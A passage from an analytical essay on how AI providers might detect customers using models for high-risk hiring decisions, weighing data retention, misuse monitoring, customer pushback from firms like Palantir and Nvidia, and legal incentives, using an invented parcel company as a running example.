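OpenAI wrote in its 2022 article that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. The threat reports it has published since 2024 describe selected cases. Anthropic's usage studies come closer to sector statistics, but they count transcripts rather than employers.

A provider could make such figures much more useful by publishing, for each sector, how many business accounts are active, how many declared the use, how many it questioned, and how many it warned or closed. The invented provider could also pick 400 of its 4,000 ranking accounts at random and ask each for evidence of human review. If 100 couldn't supply any, it could estimate that 25% of all its ranking accounts lacked review, give or take about four percentage points. Nobody currently has such an estimate. An outside auditor would have to draw the sample and read the evidence,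 since otherwise the provider would be checking its own work.

The statistics wouldn't identify the parcel company, and they shouldn't, because customers worry even about data that doesn't name them. 李 reports in *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company uses some metadata to improve its models. Businesses fear that such data could contain records of how their employees work, even with identifying details removed.

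### What customers did when Anthropic kept their requests

Several of these measures require somebody to keep customers' requests for a while, which proved unpopular when Anthropic required it in 2026. Since June 9, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). This was a change only for organisations that had zero-data-retention arrangements. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt hoping one will work. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do.

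Large customers objected anyway. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) summarises an article based partly on unnamed sources:

- Palantir demanded an irrevocable promise of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its own software.
- Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work.
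- The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.

The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters. They reportedly feared for their intellectual property, although Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees.

According to 李's account, a large US utility gave up testing Fable on critical power infrastructure because Anthropic wouldn't make an irrevocable promise, but it kept using Anthropic's products in finance and human resources, which it considered less sensitive. Companies guard their own secrets most carefully, and a job application mainly contains the applicant's private information. So the September reports are good evidence that data retention drives away engineering and security work, but weak evidence that employers would move their recruitment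 elsewhere. The reports also show companies defending their own privacy in these negotiations, while applicants don't sign the contract with the AI company and nobody asks them whether it may keep their work history for 30 days.

Both AI companies have since proposed systems that search for misuse without letting their staff read the requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the data in its own cloud account, at its own expense, and Anthropic's software sends any alerts to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity.

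This difference would matter if either company extended its system to hiring. With Anthropic's design, the parcel company's security staff might learn what the personnel department was doing. That would be enough if the company had overlooked the rules, but an employer that meant to break them could ignore the alert. OpenAI would at least see that a customer support account had triggered an "employment" alert, and could ask about it. So far, Anthropic's examples of misuse are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen passwords. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also points out that the AI company's own software still has to read the data, and that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

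Customers who dislike these measures can run a model themselves. According to 李, the defence company Northrop Grumman has long used open models on servers with no internet connection. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) warns that even restrictive licences may push users towards more open alternatives, reducing use of the safest models and investment in them. A small open-weight model could probably rank warehouse applicants well enough for an employer that wanted to avoid questions. But the parcel company used its existing account for convenience, and filling in a short form is less trouble than setting up a server. Monitoring would mostly drive away customers who know they have something to hide, and those are the customers investigators most want to find.

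### Would a provider rather not know?

If a provider acquires duties only when it learns of a high-risk use, it saves money by not looking. Making it responsible whether or not it knew gives it a reason to look, because it can stop the use before a regulator finds it. That reason exists only if someone other than the provider has a reasonable chance of finding the use.

Suppose 1,000 accounts break the rules, monitoring costs $1 million, and dealing with each account costs $2,000. Finding and dealing with all of them then costs the provider $3 million. Suppose the provider also pays a $100,000 penalty for each account that an outsider discovers first, but nothing for those it has already dealt with itself.

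| Rule and chance of outside discovery | Expected cost of not looking | Cost of looking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only if the provider knew | $0 | $3 million | Not looking |
| Penalty regardless of knowledge, 1% | $1 million | $3 million | Not looking |
| Penalty regardless of knowledge, 5% | $5 million | $3 million | Looking |

With these invented figures, the provider starts to look when outsiders find more than 3% of the accounts. A strict rule might therefore change very little if the agency enforcing it waits for complaints.

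Legal rules can penalise a company for knowing how its product is used or for failing to find out. The FDA's old wording on off-label use could have penalised manufacturers for what they knew, and the agency removed it. European device manufacturers must search for off-label use, so they can be at fault for not knowing about it. Under paragraph 12 of the draft EU guidelines, ignorance is a poor defence for a provider that leaves high-risk uses open, but a provider that clearly excludes them can pass the duties to the customer. That provider may have an incentive to write the exclusion and never check whether customers respect it. If it checked and found thousands of employers ignoring the exclusion, an authority might question whether the exclusion was serious.

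AI companies' behaviour only partly fits the argument. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that customers used to zero retention would dislike its retention rule, and that it could lose business if rivals didn't follow. Anthropic still chose to look for misuse, which a company that simply preferred ignorance wouldn't have done. It then softened the rule under pressure from business customers, who, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, bring in most of its revenue.

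Customer demand may explain the pattern better than legal duties do. Banks want help catching hackers and detecting stolen passwords, so a provider can sell them that monitoring. No employer pays a provider to find out whether its recruiters read applications. There is no public evidence that an AI company avoided looking at hiring for fear of legal duties, although such a decision would rarely leave such evidence. Microsoft opened its second review of the Israeli military's storage only after journalists published their findings, which suggests that outside discovery prompts companies to look.

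Lawmakers could weaken the incentive by combining the two medical rules. Providers would have to run specified checks for high-risk uses, and the findings wouldn't count against them if they acted promptly. This protection needs a time limit, because otherwise a provider could collect evidence of violations for years and claim it was still doing research.

### Which measure would have caught the parcel company?

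| Measure | Would it reveal the ranking? | When | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration at sign-up only | No, "customer support" was true at the time | Never | Every customer, in paperwork |
| Declaration checked against traffic | Probably, if the provider or reseller can scan the requests | Days after the first batch | Whoever scans; the company, which has to answer; applicants, whose data software reads |
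| Identity check | No | Never | Customers, especially those without accepted ID |
| Report from the reseller | Only if the reseller scans requests | With the next report | The reseller, and its customers through prices |
| Yearly report from the employer | Yes, if the personnel department realises it has to report | Up to a year later | The parcel company |
| Incident report | Very unlikely | After an applicant becomes suspicious | The applicant, who has to find the evidence |
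| Sector statistics | No, though the company might be included in a total | Months later | The provider |

Even a few days might be too slow, because the model can score 1,400 applications in well under a day. The recruiter could reject most of the applicants before anyone at the provider reads the alert.

The provider or reseller could act sooner by checking the system prompt when the customer changes it. If an account registered for customer support now had instructions to score warehouse applicants, software would immediately email the account's owner to explain the rules on human review and disclosure. The software wouldn't have to read applications or store requests, and the customer would decide what to do next. A developer could avoid the check by moving the instructions into each request. But the parcel company's developer had no reason to hide anything, and might have forwarded the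 email to the personnel department before the first rejection went out.
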